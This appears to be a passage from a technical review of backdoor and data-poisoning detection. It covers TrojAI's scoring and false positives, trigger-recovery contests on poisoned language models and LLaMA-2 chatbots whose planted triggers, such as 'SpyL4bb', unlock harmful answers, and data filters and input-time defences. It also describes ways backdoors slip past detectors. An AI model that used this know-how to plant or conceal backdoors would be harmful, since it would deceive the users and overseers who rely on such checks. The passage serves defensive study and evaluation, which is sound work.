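For each model, the detector returned a probability $p$ that the model was poisoned. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, where lower is better:

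$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. If a model is clean, an answer of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3 and an answer of 0.9999 gives a loss of 9.2, although a user who has to accept or reject the model would wrongly reject it in both cases. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones.

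The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones. A detector that gives every clean model a score of 0.6 and every poisoned model 0.7 has a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, but a user who rejected everything above 0.5 would reject every clean model. The user also needs a good threshold to get a low false positive rate from a detector with a high ROC-AUC.

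### What a hidden test set adds

A detector's results can depend heavily on who picks the test models, because someone who tests only familiar designs can miss its failures on others. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested MNTD, a detector that feeds specially optimised inputs to a model and classifies the outputs, after learning from example models. On traffic-sign models with the same simple design as its examples, MNTD had a ROC-AUC of 0.98. On three designs it had not seen, it scored between 0.47 and 0.55, which is about chance.

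All TrojAI teams were tested on the same models and couldn't choose them or leave out difficult ones. About half of the models were clean, so both false alarms and missed backdoors lowered a team's score.

In other ways the tests were easier than real use. The training models came from the same production process as the test models, so the teams knew roughly what to expect. The evaluators also tried to use only accurate models, and only poisoned models whose triggers worked reliably. They left 28,235 models unused, some because they failed these criteria and others because they were surplus.

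The accuracy requirement affects false positives because a badly trained clean model may consistently misclassify one kind of input, which can look like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues write that many of the teams' false positives were errors of this sort, even though the evaluators had tried to exclude them. Someone who checks models from a public repository doesn't have an accuracy requirement to filter out badly trained ones.

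### Clean models that many teams misjudged

To find the clean models that were hardest to recognise, the evaluators took each team's best detector in a round and counted any output above 0.5 as "poisoned". They listed the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified.

| Round | Task | Clean models in the test set | Misjudged by at least half of the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 50 | 7 (14%) |
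| 2 | Image classification | 72 | 2 (3%) |
| 3 | Image classification | 144 | 11 (8%) |
| 4 | Image classification | 144 | 6 (4%) |
| 5 | Sentiment of reviews | 252 | 36 (14%) |
| 6 | Sentiment of reviews | 240 | 16 (7%) |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 192 | 8 (4%) |
| 8 | Answering questions | 180 | 7 (4%) |
| 9 | Several language tasks | 216 | 22 (10%) |
| 10 | Object detection | 72 | 8 (11%) |
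| 11 | Traffic signs | 108 | 1 (1%) |
| 12 | Malware in PDF files | 60 | 2 (3%) |

The total is 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The false positive rate of an individual detector could be higher or lower.

The counts alone don't prove that the misjudged models have anything in common. If four teams each wrongly flagged a random 10% of the clean models, about 5% of the clean models would be flagged by at least half the teams. With eight teams, that share would be about 0.5%.

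The evaluators therefore looked for characteristics that the misjudged models shared. For each training setting, they compared the group of misjudged models with 10,000 random groups of clean models, each the same size as the misjudged group. They noted the settings on which the misjudged group differed more than 95% of the random groups did. They left out Rounds 2, 11 and 12, which had too few misjudged models.

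In Round 4, the strength of adversarial training was the only setting linked to whether a model was misjudged. This is weak evidence, because it rests on six models, and about one irrelevant setting in 20 will pass a test at the 95% level by chance. But the same link appeared in Round 5, which had 36 misjudged models. Half of those 36 were trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. Misjudged models also tended to share a dataset in Rounds 6 and 9.

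Reese and colleagues offer two explanations for the role of datasets. Natural triggers may be more common in models trained on some datasets, or the detectors may have been less accurate on models trained on data unlike the rest. They stress that they haven't established a cause, that the trends did not appear in every round, and that many models with the same settings were judged correctly. They also don't know whether the misjudged models contain natural triggers at all.

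The link with adversarial training is surprising, because Reese and colleagues say elsewhere that natural triggers caused false positives especially in models trained without it. Both statements could be true, because the count of misjudged models covers every kind of detector, and one that examines weights might flag the effects of adversarial training as tampering.

Reese and colleagues write that false positives "remained a persistent challenge throughout the program", though the teams overcame some of the difficulties. They leave to future research whether clean models with more natural weaknesses also cause more false alarms. They conclude from their patch experiments that natural triggers didn't seem to distort the programme's scores, but those experiments used models from Round 11, which had the fewest misjudged clean models, so the conclusion may not hold for Round 5 or Round 10.

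### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

TrojAI's teams mostly used trigger inversion or weight analysis. Weight analysis computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average weight and the singular values, and trains a classifier on them to tell clean models from poisoned ones.

A simpler version gives the sorted weights of each layer to a linear classifier. Sorting is necessary because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same function with their weights in different orders.

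A detector that doesn't search for inputs can't find a natural trigger, but it can still mistake a clean model's unusual weights for tampering. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, when the teams had a set of similar models for reference, but became much less effective on large models. They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew.

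Size may not be the only reason. The first round supplied 1,000 training models, but the first round with large language models supplied only 12, so weight analysis had far fewer examples to learn from just as the models got larger. But the evaluators made the large language models by fine-tuning existing ones, which should have helped weight analysis, since a defender who has the original model can look at what changed.

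Reese and colleagues also point out that a large network with a simple task has many parameters it barely needs, and that a backdoor can be spread over these without leaving a clear statistical trace.

### Detectors that worked in only one round

The evaluators also ran each detector from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers, so a detector that had learned the general signs of a backdoor should have done well on all of them, but most detectors didn't. One team's Round 3 detectors did well on Round 3 models but poorly on those from Rounds 2 and 4. A team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities got the best results. Some of its Round 4 detectors also did well on Round 2 models and reasonably well on Round 3 models.

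Detectors could also fit the training models too closely within a round. In Round 4, three submissions by the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training set but poorly on the test set. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but better on the test set, and met the programme's target for the round.

Different teams' detectors made partly different mistakes, so combining them helped. In Round 3, evaluators used the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams to train a random forest, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its cross-entropy on the holdout models was 0.148, compared with 0.233 for the best forest built from a single team's detectors. A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of 86% would also score 0.148. Five of the 17 detectors were enough for almost the same result. In Round 6, combining two teams' detectors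 lowered the cross-entropy from 0.280 to 0.203.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can try it five times, the chance of at least one success is 67%, assuming the attempts are independent. Backdoors with unreliable triggers might also leave weaker traces in the model.

To test this, the evaluators ran the detectors on poisoned models they had excluded because the triggers weren't reliable enough. In a question-answering round, official models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger produced the attacker's answer, while the excluded models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors still did almost as well on the excluded models, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

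The results for large language models were much less reassuring. The best detectors from four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. Their performance varied widely, and the worst detector was close to random guessing.

Both sets of models were small. The official test set contained only 12 models, and if half were clean, as in the programme overall, the detectors with perfect scores were tested on only six clean models. A detector that correctly cleared all six could still have an underlying false positive rate of up to 39% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

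### Searching for the trigger in a poisoned language model

In two public competitions, entrants knew that the language models were poisoned and had to find the triggers. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 used models from the Pythia family with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Entrants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80 (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*).

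The organisers gave each entry two scores from 0 to 1, both based on comparing short runs of words. The first measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when the model received the entrant's string. The second, called recall, measured how closely each planted trigger resembled the nearest string the entrant had found.

The winning team scored 0.987 for output and 0.167 for recall. Its strings almost always worked, but they were hardly more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences would be. Sentences similar to the known triggers score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall because they happen to share a few words with the planted ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the strings mostly didn't match the planted triggers.

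One reason is that a search starting from a planted trigger could often find a different string that produced the target text more strongly, so an optimiser would not necessarily stop at the original. The organisers reduced this problem in the models for the final phase, but did not eliminate it.

One team also noticed that searching for a trigger that produces one target text went much faster when the search started from a trigger for another, even an unrelated one. This fits the idea that different triggers can cause a similar shift inside a poisoned model. But some of the strings found in these searches may have produced the target text without activating a backdoor. Someone who knows the target text can often find a prompt that produces it, and running the same search on a clean Pythia model would show how often this happens.

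Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe the other contest in *Competition Report*. It took place at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, and used five poisoned chatbots based on LLaMA-2. Each chatbot had a planted trigger that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Entrants had to find a short string that had this effect when added to any request. A separate model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

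| Planted trigger | Score without a trigger | Score with the planted trigger | Best entry's score | Best entry's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | No visible resemblance |
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | Some of the same symbols |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | broL4bbIll |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | No part in common |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | GlobalWarmingIsReal |

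The 12 entries contained 58 strings, of which 27 lowered the score by at least half as much as the planted trigger did. One of the 27 exactly matched the planted trigger ILoveAppleJuice, and another matched GlobalWarmingIsReal! except for the exclamation mark. Several others shared fragments with the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues say that only one string lowered the score more than a planted trigger did, but their detailed results list two, both for the ILoveAppleJuice model.

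Some of these strings may not have used the backdoor either. Random strings had between 2% and 30% of the planted trigger's effect, depending on the model, so unusual text alone weakened the safety training somewhat. The team with the best string for the ILoveAppleJuice model had searched for text that made the chatbot's standard refusal less likely, and such text might also work on a clean chatbot.

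All five chatbots came from the same base model, so the two leading teams could compare how each one represented the 32,001 tokens in its vocabulary. A real defender would rarely have this advantage. Tokens in the planted trigger had usually changed the most, and one team used this to narrow the search to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models. For the CalatheaOrnata model, 480 tokens remained, and nobody recovered the trigger. Only the two leading teams found an effective string for the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model.

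The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data, although earlier work by two of them found that 5% was enough. Lower rates might make the changed tokens harder to spot. Neither competition asked entrants to identify clean models, so their results don't measure false positive rates.

### How many alarms would be true

When half of the models in a test set are poisoned, a detector that correctly classifies 94% of both the poisoned and the clean models is also correct in about 94% of its alarms. ODSCAN's accuracy of 0.94 comes from such a set. Backdoors are probably much rarer among the models people download, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

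Suppose that 1% of 10,000 models have a backdoor. The detector flags 94 of the 100 backdoored models and 6% of the 9,900 clean ones, which is 594. Only 94 of its 688 alarms are true, or about 14%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of models are backdoored, and the detector flags a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the clean ones, the share of true alarms is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Share of models with a backdoor | Share of alarms that are true |
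|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |

The detector is still useful for screening. In the 1% example, only six of the 9,312 models it clears have a backdoor, so a model that passes has a 0.06% chance of being backdoored, down from 1%. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but not enough to accuse a supplier of tampering.

For half of its alarms to be true at the same base rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.95% of clean models. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 314 clean models without a false alarm. None of TrojAI's first 12 rounds had that many clean models in its test set.

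A second detector could check the models that the first one flags. If it were also right 94% of the time and the two detectors' errors were independent, 71% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. But their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. In TrojAI, the clean models that many teams misjudged often had a dataset or strong adversarial training in common, so a second detector could easily flag the same clean models as the first.

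## Detection from the training data or from the live input

The detectors in the TrojAI tests had only the finished model, so they had to work out what a trigger might look like. A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples, and one who monitors a deployed model can test each input as it arrives. In both cases the data contains the trigger, but it also contains many odd examples that nobody tampered with.

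### Spectral signatures

A network gives a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) reasoned that training should strengthen the trigger's signal inside the network, because the trigger predicts the label well. So they trained a network on the suspect data and used its features to look for poisoned images.

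The method treats each label separately. It averages the features $R(x_i)$ of all images with that label, then finds the direction $v$ (of length 1) in which the features vary most around the average $\bar{R}$. Each image gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned images per label. The method removes 1.5 times that many images from each label, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest.

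Suppose ten images have the label "speed limit" and the network has only two features. Eight images are clean. Their first feature is −2, −1, 1 or 2, their second is −1 or 1, and each combination occurs once. The other two images are poisoned, and both have a first feature of 0 and a second feature of 5. Across all ten images, the first feature averages 0 and the second averages 1. The squared distances from the average add up to 20 for the first feature and 48 for the second, and the two features are uncorrelated, so $v$ points along the second. The poisoned images each score $(5-1)^2 = 16$, and the clean ones score 0 or 4. With a limit of two poisoned images, the method removes both poisoned images and one clean one.

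If the trigger raises the second feature only to 2, the squared distances for that feature add up to 14.4. The first feature then varies most, so both poisoned images score 0 and the method removes three clean images.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups almost completely if their average features are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

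Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the images with that label, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The proof requires the averages to be at least about 11 standard deviations apart with 5% poisoned, and about 24 with 1%. The method can also work at smaller distances.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, using single pixels or small X and L shapes as triggers. In the hardest case for their main network, 57 of 250 poisoned images survived the removal, compared with at most 24 in every other case. Even with those 57 images left, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data.

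However, most of the images the method removes are clean. With a limit of 250 per label, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean. Removing them hardly affected average accuracy, which stayed between 92% and 93%. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to the training data of models that process program code.

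### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) instead splits each label's images into two clusters. The method compresses the features from the last hidden layer to ten numbers per image, then groups the images with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy.

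K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the method needs a second step to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Cluster size isn't a reliable sign. Clean classes usually split about evenly, but two split 30 to 70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71. A better check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and see how it labelled the removed images. The new network mostly gave clean images the label they already had, and poisoned images the label of the class they came from. This check correctly identified every cluster in the tests.

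Both methods assume that the network's internal representations of poisoned samples differ from those of clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the two don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues did detect samples poisoned with single-pixel triggers, so the result probably also depends on the network and on how the defender looks for the separation. Attackers can also design poisoned data to remove this separation.

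### Why a trigger can look like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every defence needs some assumption of this kind. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the network more likely to label it "cat".

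But someone could have collected a similar dataset honestly, from people who photograph their cats in hats. If the two datasets were identical, a detector given only the data would have to give the same answer for both, and one answer would be wrong.

An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

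Classical statistics can find tampered data points by assuming, for example, that the clean ones follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of clean photographs, so each defence makes its own assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Other defences assume that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, which may not be true if the poisoned examples have correct labels.

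The argument applies to detectors that know nothing beyond the data. A person who sees a stop sign labelled "speed limit" knows that the label is wrong. Chen and colleagues relied on such knowledge when they summarised each cluster for the user. Among film reviews labelled negative, the typical words of the poisoned cluster included "good", "fun" and the trigger, "travelerthehorse". The hat attack leaves no such clue because all its labels are correct.

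### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a red square. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin on images with the feature when $k$ of the training images have it. (The margin is the logit of the image's given label minus the highest other logit.) The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

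$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A working trigger must be strong for some value of $k$, because it has no effect on the model's output when there are no poisoned examples but controls the output when there are enough.

To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, normally each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every image $z$, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts its margin from the images in the training half. The weight $w_{z,i}$ in this formula estimates how much image $i$ helps the network give $z$ its label. If the images in a group $G$ share a feature that no other image has, the strength of that feature is approximately

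$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in G}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in G} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin G} w_{z,i}\right)$$

where the group has $p$ of the $n$ images. Poisoned images should help one another a great deal, because each teaches the network the same trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the group with the highest value is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than any other feature, the linear formula is accurate enough and the defender knows $p$. Finding the best group exactly takes too long, so they used an approximate search with many random starts and several group sizes. They removed the 10% of images that most often ended up in the resulting groups.

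The table shows the accuracy on images with the trigger after retraining. The networks were about 87% accurate on ordinary images before any defence. ISPL is an earlier method that assumes poisoned examples don't help with clean ones.

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
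| 2. Wrong labels | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4. Wrong labels | 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5. Correct labels | 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 6. Correct labels | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 7. Correct labels, simpler attack | 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
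| 8. Correct labels, simpler attack | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method was the only one that worked in all eight experiments, although ISPL did slightly better in six of them. The two older methods did almost nothing against several of the attacks with wrong labels, far worse than their original papers reported. The amount of poison may be one reason. If the poisoned images come from all ten classes and make up 5% of CIFAR-10, they are about a third of the images with the target label, which is too many to look like outliers.

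The strongest-feature assumption failed at first in the second experiment. A random half of that dataset still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining how the network responded to the poisoned images, and a real defender wouldn't know which images those were.

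### Rare subgroups and natural shortcuts

Unusual but legitimate images can also stand apart from the rest of their class, so both older papers tested classes that contained distinct subgroups. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added cars with a trigger. Their method removed every poisoned car in all eight tests. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with other digits, and their method still had 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that training doesn't require a network to distinguish a 7 from an 8 if both have the same label, but does require it to distinguish the poisoned digits' original classes from the merged one.

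These subgroups were large, though. A rare subgroup is harder to distinguish from poison, because both are small groups that differ from the rest of their class. Chen and colleagues' check might make this worse. Suppose a class of dogs contains a few of a wolf-like breed. If the defender removes all of them and trains a new network, the network may label them "wolf", just as it would label wolves that an attacker had put in the dog class.

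The strongest-feature method has the same difficulty. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because a single extra picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. All eight datasets in their table were poisoned, but a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the method would still remove 10% of its images. Even when 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the eight experiments. The losses could be larger for rare subgroups, which have little effect on the average.

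Khaddaj and colleagues accept that their method may find a natural shortcut, such as the tennis ball, instead of the planted trigger. They argue that a stronger feature would make a better trigger anyway, so a defence need not target the planted one specifically. As with the extra labels that Neural Cleanse flagged, this makes sense if the goal is to make the model safer rather than to find evidence of tampering. But removing every picture with a tennis ball would also remove most of what the model needs to learn that class.

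*DTInspector* uses both the training data and the finished model, and looks for shortcuts more directly. *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse) reports that models are slightly more confident about poisoned training images than about clean ones. In one test, the averages were 0.95 and 0.92. Because this difference is too small to use as a filter, DTInspector takes the 50 images with the highest confidence for each label and optimises a patch that changes their predicted label. It then tries the patch on the 50 images with the lowest confidence.

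In a clean class, the patch usually changes the labels of both high- and low-confidence images. In a poisoned class, it mainly disrupts the trigger, so it has little effect on the low-confidence images, which don't have one. DTInspector was correct for 20 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset. A natural shortcut could still mislead it. For example, if the high-confidence pictures of one bird species all carried the same photographer's watermark, a patch over the watermark might change their labels and have no effect on the others.

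### Backdoors without a trigger in the data

No filter can remove a trigger that isn't in the training data. The *Lilith* attack used different patterns during training and at inference, and the inductive backdoors of Betley and colleagues depended on what the model had already learned. In both cases, the training data still contained something related to the trigger. An attacker who controls the training process can plant a backdoor without altering the data, for example by changing the code that computes the loss. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that manipulating the random numbers used in training can be enough, even if someone verifies that the training algorithm ran as prescribed.

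Filtering the training data doesn't remove natural triggers either. The models that Tao and colleagues surveyed had no poisoned examples to filter out. But anyone who wants to exploit a trigger, planted or natural, eventually has to put it into an input, where a defender can look for it.

### Mixing the input with other images

STRIP, the defence that overlays an input with clean images, relies on the strength of the trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a model that labels any digit "7" if it has a small square in the corner. When a clean 8 is blended in turn with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the model's answers vary, but when the 8 has the square, the model labels every blend "7".

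STRIP makes up to 100 blends of each input and computes the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of the model's outputs:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i} \log_2 p_{n,i}$$

Here $p_{n,i}$ is the probability of label $i$ for blend $n$. Low entropy suggests a trigger. The defender sets the threshold using clean images, for example so that 1% of them fall below it. At that setting, STRIP missed none of the tested triggers on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, but it missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. With ten blends per input, STRIP took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the original prediction.

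In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2022) got much worse results with a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. STRIP caught 0.1% to 15.6% of the images with triggers and wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of the clean ones. They conclude that STRIP is sensitive to the model's complexity.

One possible reason is that the formula averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions without measuring whether they agree. If a network gives "8" and "3" a probability of 50% each for a blend, the entropy is 1 bit, but if it gives one 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. A very confident network could therefore give a clean image a low score even if the predicted label changed from blend to blend.

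STRIP is also weak against triggers that work on only some classes, because blending in an image from another class may change the label. Gao and colleagues tested one that worked 98.2% of the time on seven classes but rarely on two others. They concluded that STRIP seems ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has some examples to set the threshold. STRIP also misses many natural triggers, as the survey of clean models showed.

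Li, Xiang and colleagues proposed a detector that first uses trigger inversion to find the target label and an approximate trigger. It then checks whether a live input's features look more like those of target-class inputs or those of inputs from other classes with the approximate trigger added. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 94.5% of the triggers with no false positives. On a set of celebrity photographs, it wrongly flagged 14.3% of the clean images, but there were at most 15 clean images in that test. The detector can't work if trigger inversion misses the backdoor.

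### Treating triggers as out-of-distribution inputs

A defender usually has clean examples but doesn't know what an input with a trigger looks like. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes backdoor detection as testing whether an input comes from the same distribution as the clean examples, which is a form of out-of-distribution detection.

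*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) tests an input using at most 30 clean images. The method pastes part of the input into each clean image and counts how often the model switches to the input's label. If that part contains a patch trigger, the model should switch nearly every time. The method also measures the reverse effect, then uses the clean images to learn which results are normal. But a trigger spread faintly over the whole picture mixes with its ordinary features, so no single part contains it. For these triggers, the method adds random noise and checks whether the label changes.

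The approach works best when the trigger is strange. Xian and colleagues give the example of a film review containing the meaningless words "mn" and "ak". A method called ONION can find such words because removing them makes the sentence much more natural. Their other example changes the opening of a review from "Manages to be original" to "Will have been managing to be original". If the unusual tense is the trigger, there is no strange word to remove. A trigger in an image can also be an ordinary object, such as a hat, a fork or an apple.

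An unfamiliar trigger can pass a confidence threshold if it resembles an ordinary new object. Similarly, most unfamiliar photographs passed the thresholds of the ImageNet models described at the start. The photographs that failed were all clean, so a backdoor detector with the same thresholds would have flagged them all as attacks.

### Altering one region at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) tests a wider range of triggers and describes TRIM, a method that needs only the model's predicted labels. TRIM uses a separate image model to divide the image into regions, and skips any that cover more than a quarter of it, since these probably contain the main object. It replaces each remaining region in turn with a plausible reconstruction and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as suspicious. It then repairs all the suspicious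 regions together and uses the label of the repaired image.

TRIM cut the average attack success rate from 97.9% to 3.8% across five kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. The table shows its results for four harder kinds of trigger, alongside those of a competing method, FLARE. The first three tests used CIFAR-10 and the last used ten classes from ImageNet.

| Trigger | Success without a defence | Success with FLARE | Success with TRIM | Clean images wrongly flagged by TRIM |
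|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two triggers in one image | 91.6% | 11.5% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| One trigger in several scattered pieces | 88.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Input-aware trigger, different for each image | 98.1% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| Object that fits the scene (VSSC) | 91.6% | 35.6% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

The last row is encouraging because TRIM doesn't depend on the trigger being strange. It only checks whether a region determines the label, so it should also remove some natural triggers. For the same reason, a suspicious region isn't proof of a backdoor. In a landscape with a small bird, the bird may determine the correct label, and TRIM would then erase it. This may partly explain why accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 91.9% to 85.8% in the main tests.

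TRIM can also be slow. Its high-quality reconstruction takes about six seconds each time on a fast graphics card. But a simpler method takes 0.02 seconds, and TRIM saves time by caching regions it has already processed.

### False alarms on clean but unusual inputs

The clean images in most of these tests resemble those used to set the threshold. *IDEA* (2026) examines what happens when they don't, using AI agents that operate apps by looking at the screen. Its detector flags an input when one region of the screen dominates the agent's decision or when the user's instruction no longer controls that decision. The intended false positive rate was 1%.

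Apps that were missing from the agent's training data didn't cause extra false alarms, and neither did six kinds of harmless change to the input. But some atypical clean screens had a 12.5% to 16.5% chance of setting off the alarm once they had passed an initial check. A user whose work involves many such screens would get far more false alarms than average.

Setting the threshold with data similar to the test inputs can help limit false positives. When the calibration and test screens shared an unusual format, *IDEA* wrongly flagged 8 of 800 clean steps, the intended 1%. If the inputs change and the defender doesn't recalibrate, the limit on false positives is no longer guaranteed.

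## What has been proved about the limits of detection

A theorem can show whether a better detector would catch the backdoors that current ones miss, but only for attackers and detectors that fit its definitions. Tests on particular models can't show this. Some theorems concern how little clean data reveal about poisoned data, and others concern attackers who use cryptography to hide a backdoor in the finished model.

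### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues start with a fair coin. If it lands heads, all $N$ training samples come from a clean distribution $P_0$. If it lands tails, each sample comes from a poisoned distribution $P_b$ with probability $\gamma$, and from the clean one otherwise:

$$P_1 = (1-\gamma)P_0 + \gamma P_b$$

A sample is an input together with its label, so an attacker can change either. The detector has to work out how the coin landed. Its error is the average of its false positive rate and the share of poisoned cases it misses:

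$$R = \tfrac12 \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{clean}] + \tfrac12 \Pr[\text{no alarm} \mid \text{poisoned}]$$

Guessing gives an error of 0.5. Pichler and colleagues compare four types of detector, each with more information than the one before.

| Type | What it sees of the training | What it knows about clean data | What it knows about poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finished model | Some clean samples | Nothing |
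| 1 | The whole training set | Some clean samples | Nothing |
| 2 | The whole training set | The exact distribution | Nothing |
| 3 | The whole training set | The exact distribution | The exact distribution |

Trigger inversion is of Type 0, since it works with a finished model and a few clean images.

Someone who has the training set can train a model on it and give that model to a Type 0 detector. Someone who knows the clean distribution can draw samples from it and run a Type 1 detector. A good Type 0 detector would therefore provide a good detector of every other type. So if no Type 2 detector can reach a certain error, no Type 0 or Type 1 detector can either.

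### How much training data a universal detector needs

The theorem is about universal detectors. A detector is universal if its error stays at or below some limit $\alpha$ for every allowed pair of clean and poisoned distributions.

The pairs need some restriction, because nobody could detect poison that has the same distribution as the clean data. Pichler and colleagues allow only pairs that overlap by at most $\beta$, where the overlap is the amount of probability the two distributions share. For example, if clean samples are equally likely to take any of ten values and poisoned samples always take the same one of those values, the overlap is 0.1.

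Let $K$ be the number of possible samples. A universal Type 2 detector can exist only if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta K - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

Suppose there are a million possible samples, and both the overlap and the error limit are 0.1. Then $\ln 2\alpha$ is −1.609, and the bound is

$$-0.80 + \sqrt{0.65 + 99{,}999 \times 1.609} \approx 400$$

With fewer than about 400 training samples, every Type 2 detector has an error above 0.1 for at least one allowed pair.

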